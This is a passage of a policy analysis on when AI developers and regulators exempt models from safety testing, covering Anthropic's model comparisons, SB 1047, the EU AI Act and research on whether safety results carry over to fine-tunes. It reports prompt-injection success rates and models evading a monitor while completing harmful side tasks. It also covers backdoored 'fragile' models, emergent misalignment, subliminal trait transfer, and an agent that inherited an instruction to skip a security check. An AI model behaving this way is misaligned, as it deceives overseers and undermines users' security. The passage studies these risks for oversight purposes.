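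Anthropic calls the change a clarification, and notes that its past arguments for why models fell below the old threshold would also work for the new one. This does not really answer the complaint, because those arguments would work for any higher threshold. A better reply for Opus 4.8 is that Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview under the old definition and found that it did not qualify, so if Opus 4.8 is weaker than Mythos Preview, it falls below the old threshold too. The complaint has more force against later models that exceed Mythos Preview, because Anthropic has assessed them only under the new definition.

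Both sides also give too little weight to the fact that Mythos Preview was not generally available. Comparing Opus 4.8 with it can put an upper bound on what Opus 4.8 is able to do, but can't show how many people will use Opus 4.8 or what they will use it for. Opus 4.8 looks like a considerable advance over Opus 4.7, the previous model on general release. In a test based on the Firefox browser, with safety filters off, it produced a complete working attack on 8.8% of targets, compared with 1.2% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic did consider the wider release in its alignment assessment, adding the risks that the model might undermine research at other AI companies or decisions by major governments. It judged both risks low because the model showed little tendency to act that way.

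### What does not pass down from a stronger model

A weaker model can be easier to manipulate than a stronger one. Opus 4.8 was much more vulnerable than Mythos Preview to attackers who hid instructions in material it read while operating a computer. According to the LessWrong post, an attacker allowed 200 attempts succeeded 57% of the time against Opus 4.8 even with safeguards on, compared with 21.4% for Mythos Preview and 14.3% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have missed this fourfold increase in attack success since Opus 4.7 if it had assumed that a less capable model was safer in every respect instead of testing Opus 4.8 directly.

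The autumn releases follow the same pattern, and neither model is safer in every respect. In its public summaries, Anthropic (2026) reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 7.1% of the time against Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% of the time against Opus 5.5. The company also tested whether the models could carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. On one test, with the model's reasoning hidden from the monitor, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time and Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time.

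Anthropic notes that a less capable model can still pose a misalignment risk. It gave Haiku 5.5 only automated tests for weapons risks, but tested the model's behaviour directly. This division is sensible because capability predicts behaviour poorly.

The inherited tests have a related weakness when models do the testing. The auditor that examined Opus 4.1 was built on Opus 4. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic used Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 without safeguards to help run or score about 2,600 test sessions. The LessWrong author worries that closely related models share assumptions, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it appears. If an older model and its successor have the same blind spot, a short follow-up assessment by the older one is unlikely to reveal it.

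### Inheriting a verdict without its safeguards

Anthropic also had to decide which safeguards each model in the 5.5 generation needed. Expert red-teamers and the company judged that Opus 5.5 did not reach the threshold for novel weapons, but Anthropic still gave it broader safeguards that restrict some biology research. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5.5 was also below the threshold, partly because it was less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests, and gave it the narrower safeguards used for Opus 5.

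Sonnet can be judged below the threshold if it is no better than Opus 5.5, but it must be substantially worse at the relevant biology to justify weaker safeguards than Opus 5.5 has. The two models scored close together on Anthropic's general capability index, at 167.93 and 169.12, and on three automated tests related to known weapons.

Anthropic argues that developing new weapons takes other skills. It estimates that Sonnet 5.5 is about as good at these as Opus 5 or worse, and much worse than Opus 5.5, and reports that the model struggled with longer, open-ended research tasks. This may well be right, but experts are better than automated tests at judging open-ended research. If Anthropic could fund only one human test of Sonnet 5.5, it should have asked biologists to compare the model with Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 on such tasks. A trial of whether Sonnet 5.5 helps people make known weapons would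 have been less useful, because Anthropic already assumes that it does.

The same reasoning supports most of Haiku 5.5's exemption, since Anthropic also assumes that Haiku can help with known weapons. For novel weapons, Anthropic placed it above Sonnet 5 but below Opus 5, and well below Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, both of which had gone through expert red-teaming. Haiku beat Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on the part of a test that involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences, but it struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences. Haiku's gap in ability is much wider than Sonnet's was, so its lighter safeguards are easier to defend.

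### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, covers new frontier models that the company plans to release, and AI agents that substantially advance the frontier, even if only staff use them. It also covers major changes to how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as publishing its weights, if those changes make earlier safety findings outdated. It covers incremental updates and distilled models only if their capabilities rise by an unexpectedly large amount, and it has no equivalent of the fourfold rule.

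This list is better than Anthropic's old rule because a change in access can trigger an evaluation even if the model is no more capable. The provision on updates is weaker, because OpenAI can't discover an unexpected improvement without testing for it. The exemption therefore makes sense only if every update gets at least a light evaluation. The framework does provide for automated tests that can be run often, with deeper expert investigations where needed.

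Outsiders can find it hard to tell what such an exemption means in practice, as the release of GPT-4.1 showed. OpenAI released the model to software developers in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that system cards are the AI industry's main way of telling the public what testing was done. When GPT-4.1 came to ChatGPT the following month, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, replied that the model added no new ways for users to interact with it and was not more intelligent than o3, which already had a system card. OpenAI also published some of GPT-4.1's safety scores on a new web page.

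The missing system card means that OpenAI did not publish a full account of its testing. It doesn't prove that the company skipped the tests, and the later scores show that it ran at least some. Anthropic, however, stated which tests it had left out for Haiku 5.5 and why, so critics could argue with the decision. Heidecke's comparison with o3 may have justified less testing, but it was a poor reason to publish less, since OpenAI could have made the same argument in a short document on the day of release.

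Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, has moved from numerical triggers for evaluation to its own judgement of how much a model has improved. The first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, aimed for an evaluation after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The February 2025 version replaced these figures with a plan to regularly test the company's most powerful models, along with any that might show an exceptional jump in ability. Under the September 2025 version, Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

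Google's best-known dispute was over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it made available to the public in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing the first model card. Google described the initial release as experimental and said that it had already done safety testing. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking an international pledge to be open about such tests, and Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. The complaint was about late and incomplete publication and did not establish that Google had released the model untested. But when a report is late, outsiders can't object to a missing test until people are already using the model.

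OpenAI has since published more about its updates. Its safety document for the August 2026 change to ChatGPT included capability results, even though the change was an update within an existing generation. SB 53 now also limits companies' discretion by requiring transparency reports, regardless of their own policies. But if a model is below the law's compute threshold, a company could still do what OpenAI did with GPT-4.1 and release it without disclosing which tests it had run.

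## Exemption by vendor declaration

A developer that skips a test under its own policy is accountable mainly to its critics. When a law accepts a vendor declaration, the developer must also put its reasons on record and may face a penalty if they are false. A useful declaration identifies the model or product, states which condition for exemption it meets, gives the evidence, and is signed by someone the authorities can hold responsible.

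Regulators usually file declarations without approving them first and check some later, which keeps the system cheap to run. The drawback, as with the EU Code's comparison rule, is that the company decides whether it qualifies for the exemption.

### California's limited duty exemption

Early drafts of SB 1047 let developers exempt their own models through a "limited duty exemption". The 5 June 2024 draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) allowed a developer to exempt a model above the bill's compute and cost thresholds if it could give "reasonable assurance" that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one.

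A capability was hazardous if it made certain disasters significantly easier to cause. Such disasters included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The developer had to leave a reasonable margin for safety and allow for later modifications, such as new tools, fine-tuning or the removal of safeguards. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to demonstrate it.

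The March draft set a higher standard of proof than the June draft. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the March draft, describes a "positive safety determination", for which the developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. The June draft required only reasonable assurance and specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. The change was realistic, since no set of tests can exclude every possibility, but it left the developer to decide how much assurance was reasonable.

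A developer could claim the exemption before training only if the planned model would be no more capable in general than a model that was already exempt, or than one outside the bill's scope that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities. If one company had tested a large model and obtained an exemption for it, a second company planning a weaker model could have relied on that exemption without running any tests. Only the leading developers would therefore have had to do the expensive testing.

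This comparison was stricter than the EU Code's in one respect. It did not allow even minor increases in capability, so a series of exempt models should not have gradually become more capable. But the developer had to forecast the capability of a model that did not exist yet. And as with the EU's security waiver, a model that was weaker overall could still have been better at a dangerous task.

A developer without a suitable comparison could still train its model if it protected the model against theft, was able to shut it down, and wrote a safety protocol specifying the tests it would run. If the tests after training gave reasonable assurance, it could claim the exemption then. This later claim excused the developer only from the duties that would otherwise have followed evaluation, including mandatory safeguards before release and a yearly certification that it was complying with the law.

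In either case the developer had to send a certification, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. A claim made before training had to state its basis, and one made afterwards also had to include the test methods and results. The claim did not need the Division's approval. A developer filing after training could offer the model to the public for up to 30 days before sending the state any evidence.

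### What followed if the claim was false

Under the draft, a developer that had wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith before training remained in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the ordinary duties. This encouraged developers to check their forecasts as soon as they had a model to test.

The 30-day limit was less sensible. Some faults emerge only after months of use, and a developer that found one on day 60 had no express protection for reporting it. The developer might have kept quiet for fear of a lawsuit, even though the state would have wanted to know about the fault.

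An exemption gave no protection if it was "unreasonable", meaning that the developer had reached the wrong answer by ignoring a foreseeable risk or a foreseeable weakness in its tests. A risk or weakness was foreseeable if the developer of a comparable model had identified it by the time of release. It was also foreseeable if the Division, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or a testing or standards body that either of them cited had identified it by then.

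This rule would have raised the standard of care with each new discovery. But the draft did not require the other developer to have published its finding, so a company could have been at fault for missing something that only a rival knew. The first company to encounter a new danger, though, could have missed it without making its exemption unreasonable.

California's Attorney General could sue over violations. The maximum civil penalty was 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million if the compute cost $100 million. Lying in the certification was perjury, but prosecutors would have had to prove that the signer knew the statement was false, which would have been especially hard when it was a forecast about a model nobody had built.

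### Why the Assembly removed it

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, proposed abolishing the exemption for two reasons. The first was timing. The analysis quotes the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, calling the exemption a "catch-22" because a developer had to test a model to show that it qualified, but had to show this before training the model.

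The Chamber was right that nobody can test a model before it exists, but the June draft's ban on training was much narrower than the Chamber described. The draft forbade training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Otherwise, a developer that could not claim the exemption in advance could train the model under the required precautions and claim the exemption later.

The committee's second, more fundamental reason was that the bill treated all models above the compute threshold as inherently risky, so it made "little sense" to exempt some of them completely. Yet the committee accepted in the same analysis that models trained with 10^26 operations might turn out to be completely harmless, and that within five years it might make no sense to test them rigorously. It wanted to deal with this by letting the Division change the compute threshold from 2027. In effect, developers would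 no longer be able to claim exemptions for individual models, but the regulator could exempt a whole tier.

The committee also made outside audits compulsory. From 2028, developers would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The June draft had provided only for voluntary accreditation.

The main argument against removing the exemption is that removal raised the cost of complying with the bill without making harmless models any safer. The first models above a new threshold may well have no hazardous capabilities, and a developer whose tests have shown this gains little from maintaining a shutdown procedure and filing certificates every year. The exemption also gave open-weight developers a clear way to show that they could publish a large model.

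This matters more if the remaining duties are costly. The committee called them "not onerous" and said developers already claimed to do much of the work. If so, the exemption would have saved developers little, and abolishing it sacrificed little to keep every large model under supervision. Opponents who expected heavy costs had more reason to want the exemption back, although the Chamber attacked it.

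The committee was right to remove the exemption that developers could claim before training, which let them skip tests based on a forecast. It had less reason to remove the exemption they could claim after training, which depended on test results. It could have kept that exemption and required one of its new auditors to confirm the results.

### Declaring a product not high-risk in the EU

The EU AI Act uses declarations for AI systems, the products that people build on models. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring, and the Act normally treats any system intended for one of these uses as high-risk. Among other duties, the provider of a high-risk system must test it before sale against measures and thresholds chosen in advance.

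Article 6(3) lets a provider avoid these duties if its system poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
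- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment in one of the listed uses.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, so a tool that predicts which job applicants will perform well would not qualify for the exemption. A tool that converts applications into a standard format might qualify.

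Under Article 6(4), the provider must document its assessment before putting the system on the market, register the system in an EU database, and give the assessment to national authorities if they ask. As in California's draft, nobody has to approve the claim first. But the claim is mostly about what the product is for. An authority can partly check that by reading the instructions and advertisements, which is much easier than checking whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

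Under the European Commission's *Article 80*, an authority evaluates the classification when it doubts a provider's claim that a system is not high-risk. If it finds the system to be high-risk, it orders the provider to comply by a deadline. A provider that misclassified its system to get around the rules can be fined for that alone, but one that made an honest mistake faces a fine only if it then fails to comply. For most breaches of a provider's duties, the AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for smaller companies.

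This treatment of honest mistakes is better than California's 30-day limit, because a provider can correct an error whenever someone finds it. But it also tempts a provider that is unsure to declare its system harmless and comply only if an authority notices. The authority could then fine the provider for the original declaration only by proving that the provider intended to evade the rules.

### What the Digital Omnibus removed

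The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026, kept the registration requirement but shortened the form. The Commission had proposed abolishing registration for these systems, which a summary by the Council of the European Union describes as reducing the burden on providers. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

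Providers must still register their name, the system's name and purpose, its market status, and the exemption condition it meets. They no longer have to list the member states where the system is available or summarise why they consider it not high-risk. An outsider can therefore learn that a company believes its hiring tool performs a "narrow procedural task", but not the company's reasons.

Omitting the summary saves the provider very little work, because it must write the full assessment anyway and could have copied a few sentences from it. That saving is outweighed by the loss of information that would have helped journalists, rivals and job applicants notice a doubtful claim. Under Article 80, authorities are expected to use the database when deciding what to check. A national authority may now also find it harder to tell whether a system is on sale in its country.

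Nobody knows yet how well the scheme works, since the rules for the listed uses apply only from 2 December 2027. The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines with practical examples by February 2026, but they were still in draft in July, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The Commission has time to restore some of what the Omnibus removed, for instance by publishing a model assessment and encouraging providers to release their own assessments voluntarily.

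### Trusting a company's record

A declaration might deserve more trust if the company has a good record. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software as well as drugs, tested this idea in its Software Precertification Pilot Program, or Pre-Cert, from 2017 to 2022. Nine companies took part, including Apple, Fitbit and Roche.

The FDA planned to assess each company's culture and working methods, including how it handled patient safety, product quality and cybersecurity. A company that did well could have sold lower-risk software with a shorter review or none at all. In return, it would have monitored how its products performed in use and shared the data with the agency.

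The Pre-Cert pilot ended without becoming a permanent programme. In its closing report of September 2022, the FDA concluded that it could not adopt the approach unless Congress changed the law. The agency had to keep using its ordinary procedures during the pilot and had few products to test the new approach on, so the pilot did not show whether good companies make products that need less review. Several US senators had questioned whether the FDA had the authority to run such a scheme and how it would measure a company's excellence.

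Harrison.ai, an Australian company that makes AI for reading medical scans, has petitioned the FDA for a narrower exemption. It asked the agency to let makers of certain radiology software skip further reviews before sale if they have already had a product of that kind cleared. It is unclear whether the FDA has granted the request.

The petition has a better basis than Pre-Cert, because a company that has been through one review has shown it can produce the right evidence for at least one product. But its next product may detect a different disease or be trained on different scans, so a company that built a good detector of collapsed lungs could still build a poor detector of brain haemorrhages.

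A clean record also provides less statistical evidence than one might expect. If a company has released n similar products without a serious fault, the highest fault rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten products, this upper limit is about 26%. To show that the risk was below the 0.83% break-even point in the earlier invented example, the company would need about 360 products without a fault. Even that assumes that the products are alike and that any fault would have been found. No AI developer has released nearly that many frontier models, so a developer's record can support a decision to run fewer tests but cannot replace testing.

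### How declarations have compared with outside checks

No large study compares AI developers' safety declarations with independent findings. The closest evidence comes from METR, which has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports with access to unpublished material. Anthropic's reports are similar to declarations because the company states that a risk is low and uses that conclusion to justify its decisions, though they are not declarations under any law.

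Anthropic made an early declaration that resembled an exemption granted in advance. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company argued that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was very low and that the same assessment would apply to some future models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered the later Opus 4.6, found that the company had generally presented its evidence clearly, although more analysis would have improved it in places.

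METR was more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 report on the danger that AI could automate AI research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR questioned the weight Anthropic had given a survey, because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

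The same issue arose with the next report, in August. Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but probably not yet doubled its pace (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). In November, METR concluded that the August report had understated the speedup.

METR published that review alongside a separate assessment of Anthropic's progress. METR estimated that by October the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the speedup to AI.

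The two headline figures do not directly contradict each other. Anthropic compared its research speed with that of an imagined company without AI help, while METR compared recent progress with earlier progress. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for, say, 60% of the increase, AI alone has made progress only 1.6 times as fast. METR also used data up to late October, three months after the end of the period covered by the August report. The case for understatement therefore depends on METR's review of the report, not on the difference between "less than two" and "about two".

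Under Anthropic's policy, a dramatic speed-up is part of the condition for compulsory outside review, so the company's estimate of its own acceleration helps determine whether outsiders must check that estimate. thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed that threshold. Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

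None of this shows that Anthropic was dishonest, but a sincere company can still be wrong about its own safeguards. thezvi notes that METR's own team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. Anthropic also invited METR in and gave it internal data and about 15 interviews with key staff. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed in the same August report that a gap in a classifier had gone unnoticed for eleven months. As a result, Anthropic had to revise an earlier risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons.

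Anthropic could also redact anything in METR's assessment, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes McCandlish as accepting that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that full disclosure would reveal commercial secrets and show competitors how to go faster. METR could at least state how much access it received and which conclusions depended on redacted material.

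Declarations are still useful for facts that a tester cannot observe. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, it asked the company to complete an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. OpenAI did not use the declaration to avoid the tests.

These cases come mostly from one company that volunteered for scrutiny, so they cannot show how often declarations are wrong across the industry. Companies that refuse outside checks may well be less accurate. The known errors suggest that a law should guard against optimism and oversights at least as much as against lying.

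### Making a declaration credible

A fine deters a deliberate lie if the expected penalty is larger than the gain. Let G be what the company saves by making a false declaration, a the share of declarations that the regulator audits, d the chance that an audit detects the falsehood, and F the fine. Lying doesn't pay when

a × d × F > G.

Suppose an audit is a full evaluation that detects the problem 60% of the time. With the maximum fines in SB 1047's June draft for a model that cost $100 million to train, the regulator would need to audit at least these shares of declarations:

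| What the company saves by lying | $10 million fine | $30 million fine |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million (the evaluation) | 8.3% | 2.8% |
| $2.5 million (the evaluation and a short delay) | 42% | 14% |
| $20 million (a long delay) | Impossible | Impossible |

Random audits work well in the first row. If a regulator audited one declaration in ten, at $0.5 million per audit, the average cost would be only $50,000 per declaration. In the last row, even auditing every model would not deter false declarations, because the company would gain more than it could expect to lose. Fines should therefore be based on the company's revenue or its gain from the false claim rather than on training cost, especially now that some leading models are relatively cheap to train.

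Protecting whistleblowers can raise the chance of catching a lie with little added burden, since employees may know about one that no test would reveal. The June draft barred developers from preventing or punishing reports to the Attorney General.

Fines and whistleblowers do little about a company that sincerely believes its mistaken claim. Heavy penalties can even make honest errors harder to correct by discouraging the company from looking for problems or reporting them. Random audits are better here because the auditor tests the model, regardless of what the company believed. However, the auditor needs to confirm that it has received the same model that customers use, which is a technical problem.

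Independence matters as much as expertise. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo and three other economists, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The researchers randomly assigned other auditors to factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories they inspected reduced their pollution.

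AI models are harder to measure than smoke, but the conflict of interest is the same. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free access to their models. Refusing payment removes the most obvious problem, but METR still depends on companies to invite it. A law could go further by letting the regulator choose the auditor, charging developers a common fee and guaranteeing the auditor access.

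Disclosure costs less than an audit and can reveal both honest and dishonest errors. Because Anthropic had published its reasons for testing Opus 4.8 lightly, outsiders could challenge them. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) praises the August report for revealing alarming facts that the company did not have to disclose. If regulators punish such candour, companies will write vaguer reports. A developer that promptly reports and corrects its own mistake should therefore face a much smaller penalty than one that waits for an auditor to find it.

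A sensible law would require published reasons with every declaration and audits of a random sample. For open-weight models, the audit should come before release.

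## Whether safety results carry over within a model family

Anthropic's light testing of smaller models, the EU Code's comparison rule and the lenient treatment of fine-tunes all rest on the assumption that one model's test results are evidence about related models. Researchers can check this by making one change to a model and testing it before and after. Developers also publish scores for siblings, which are models of about the same generation that differ mainly in size. How much carries over depends on the change and on whether the test measures what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work.

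### Fine-tuning on harmless data

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on ordinary questions and answers. Both models then gave more harmful responses than before, although the training data contained nothing harmful. Fine-tuning on this scale uses far less compute than the EU's one-third threshold. Later researchers have asked how large the effect is and how reliably anyone can measure it.

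Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, produced 150 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) by fine-tuning two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They used two general-purpose datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, with 14,624 question-and-answer pairs each and nothing related to safety. They repeated each fine-tuning run five times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. They then gave every model 440 unsafe requests and used an automated judge to count how many each model fulfilled.

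Fine-tuning on these datasets made the models substantially more compliant in every case, but chance affected the size of the increase. In the most extreme case, Llama models fine-tuned on four passes through Dolly fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. That is a difference of about 40 requests between models with the same parent, data and settings. Some of it arose because models choose their words partly at random. A company that fine-tuned once and tested once couldn't tell whether its model was more or less compliant than is typical for that setup.

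Fraser and colleagues also replaced the human-written answers with Llama's own answers to the same questions. Training on these did much less damage, and one pass through the Dolly version made the model slightly safer. The harm therefore seems to come mainly from new content or a new format rather than from fine-tuning itself. However, companies usually fine-tune a model to teach it something new.

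*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with less alarming results. The researchers fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 billion to 8 billion weights, on five harmless datasets. They used four training set-ups and five passes through the data, which gave 400 checkpoints in total. They tested the checkpoints on 1,840 unsafe prompts from several benchmarks.

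On the four datasets where the researchers could check the answers, safety generally fell during the first two passes and then recovered. By the end, both 8-billion-weight models were about as safe as when they started, and the 4-billion-weight Qwen model was safer. Only the small Llama model became more harmful on average. The last checkpoint was usually the best at its task, so a company would be most likely to release that one.

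Part of the apparent harm came from a measurement error. Two of the datasets required very short answers, such as "yes" or the letter of a multiple-choice option. Some Qwen models learned to answer this way and began replying to unsafe requests with a single letter too. Llama Guard, an AI judge of harmful content, marked many of those replies as unsafe, although a single letter would not help anyone do harm.

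The choice of judge affected the results even when the answers made sense. For models fine-tuned on Alpaca, Llama Guard and a judge that checks only whether a model fulfilled the request gave different results for how safety had changed. Both can be right, since a model can comply with a bad request in a harmless way. For example, Fraser and colleagues found that a Llama model and a Mistral model both fulfilled a request for hate speech, but only the Mistral model's answer was highly toxic.

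The two studies probably disagree partly because Fraser and colleagues counted compliance, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly counted harmful content. A developer that claims its fine-tune is "as safe as the original" should therefore have tested both models with the same benchmark and judge, and should name them.

### Fine-tunes that people have published

Models fine-tuned in a laboratory may not resemble the ones people download. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, audited public derivatives of two small models on 15 benchmarks covering harmful requests, help with cyberattacks, needless refusals and general ability. The table shows the change in points relative to the instruction-trained Llama-3.2-1B. Positive numbers are improvements, which in the first two columns means safer answers.

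| Public fine-tune | Harmful requests | Cyber misuse | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 | −29.9 | −12.5 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | −5.7 | +4.3 | −12.0 |
| code-instruct | −3.1 | −2.1 | −12.4 |
| CyberXP_Agent | −2.0 | +16.2 | −9.9 |
| Abliterated | −1.9 | +0.7 | −1.9 |
| APIGen-FC | −1.1 | −4.9 | −8.7 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | +6.2 | +11.6 | −5.4 |

The average loss on harmful requests is 3.1 points. Han and Takahashi give 4.9, but their average includes the Llama model from before instruction training, which is an ancestor of the tested model, not a derivative. Without the worst fine-tune, the average loss falls to 1.3 points. An exemption based on the average would therefore suit most of these models but fail badly for the worst fine-tune.

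In three of the seven cases, the scores for harmful requests and cyber misuse moved in opposite directions, so a light test of one would have been misleading about the other. The derivatives of the second model, Qwen3-1.7B, did no worse on average on harmful requests but refused more harmless ones. The sample is small, favours well-documented models and includes some that their makers deliberately made less safe, so it can't show how common serious damage is.

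The same study contains some of the better evidence for carry-over. Han and Takahashi found a pattern in the parent model's internal activity that is associated with safe answers, and turned it into a small patch. When they added the patch to the Llama derivatives without retraining them, the models' safety score on harmful requests rose by an average of 8.5 points, more than they had lost. The derivatives must have kept enough of the parent's internal structure for one patch to work on many of them. The patch also made the Qwen models safer, but with a larger increase in needless refusals or a larger loss of general ability than in the Llama derivatives.

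### The limits of testing before an update

Fine-tuning experiments can show what usually happens to a model, but a regulator might want a guarantee. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no black-box test, which observes only a model's inputs and outputs, can guarantee good behaviour after an update.

Their theorem uses a list of forbidden answers to particular questions. A model is aligned if it gives none of them, and robust to a set of training data if it remains aligned after a single training step on that data, whatever the size of the step. The theorem states that an aligned model is not necessarily robust, and that even unlimited black-box testing cannot distinguish a robust model from one that is not. It holds under mild technical conditions for any non-empty list and any non-empty set of training data.

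The result applies to models that have more weights than they need to produce their behaviour, as large language models generally do. Two such models can give identical answers to every question and still change differently under the same training. A second theorem shows that hidden misbehaviour can grow in proportion to the spare capacity.

The researchers then deliberately trained fragile versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They tested each model, gave it one training step on 32 harmless examples, and tested it again:

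| Test | Ordinary Llama, before and after | Fragile Llama, before and after | Fragile Mistral, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests | 97.5%, 97.3% | 95.4%, 8.5% | 94.8%, 4.4% |
| Safe answers to HarmfulQA, another such set | 96.6%, 96.5% | 94.7%, 42.7% | 97.5%, 46.0% |
| Correct answers to trivia questions | 58.8%, 58.2% | 54.9%, 6.2% | 61.4%, 12.6% |
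| Recovery of supposedly forgotten private facts | 0%, 0% | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% |

Before the update, the ordinary Mistral answered 85.2% of AdvBench prompts safely and the fragile Mistral answered more of them safely, so a buyer who compared the two on that test would have chosen the sabotaged model.

The trigger worked with new examples from the same dataset and mostly worked with Dolly, but a training step on school maths problems left both fragile models largely safe. The trigger also failed when the researchers made the step a tenth of the size. They do not claim that normal training produces fragile models, and their ordinary models barely changed after a single step.

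The theorem rules out proof that a parent model's safety results carry over to a fine-tune. If the original developer is honest and most earlier fine-tunes have turned out well, the parent's results are still some evidence about the next one. They are almost worthless if the developer might have planted a fault, because it could have trained the model to pass any test it knew about. A company that fine-tunes a model from a source it doesn't trust needs to test the result itself, and to test it again after further training.

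### Faults that spread beyond the training task

Testing a fine-tuned model only on the task it was tuned for isn't enough, because fine-tuning can also change how it behaves on unrelated tasks. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models began to give malicious or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. In a 2026 follow-up in *Nature*, they reported misaligned answers in as many as half of cases for some models.

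The training examples in this work were themselves bad, unlike those in Dolly or Alpaca. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, the broader misbehaviour largely disappeared. So the risk is greatest when the assistant in the training data acts against its user's interests, which could happen by accident if a company trains on poor-quality code or dishonest sales conversations.

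Faults can also pass from one model to another through data that looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any suspicious sequences and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student also came to prefer owls, and a misaligned teacher passed on misalignment in the same way. The effect mostly vanished when the teacher and student came from different base models.

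This is evidence of carry-over, but it does not support exemptions. A shared base made it easier for the student to inherit a fault that nobody could see in the data. If testers missed a fault in the teacher, the teacher's pass would make the student look safe when it was most likely to have the same fault.

Related systems can share faults through written instructions too. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno (2026) on a system in which one AI agent repeatedly rewrites another. When the experimenters tampered with the tasks used to measure progress, the first agent added a standing instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further development on clean tasks. An exemption granted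 only because the weights were the same would have left this fault undetected.

### Compression and distillation

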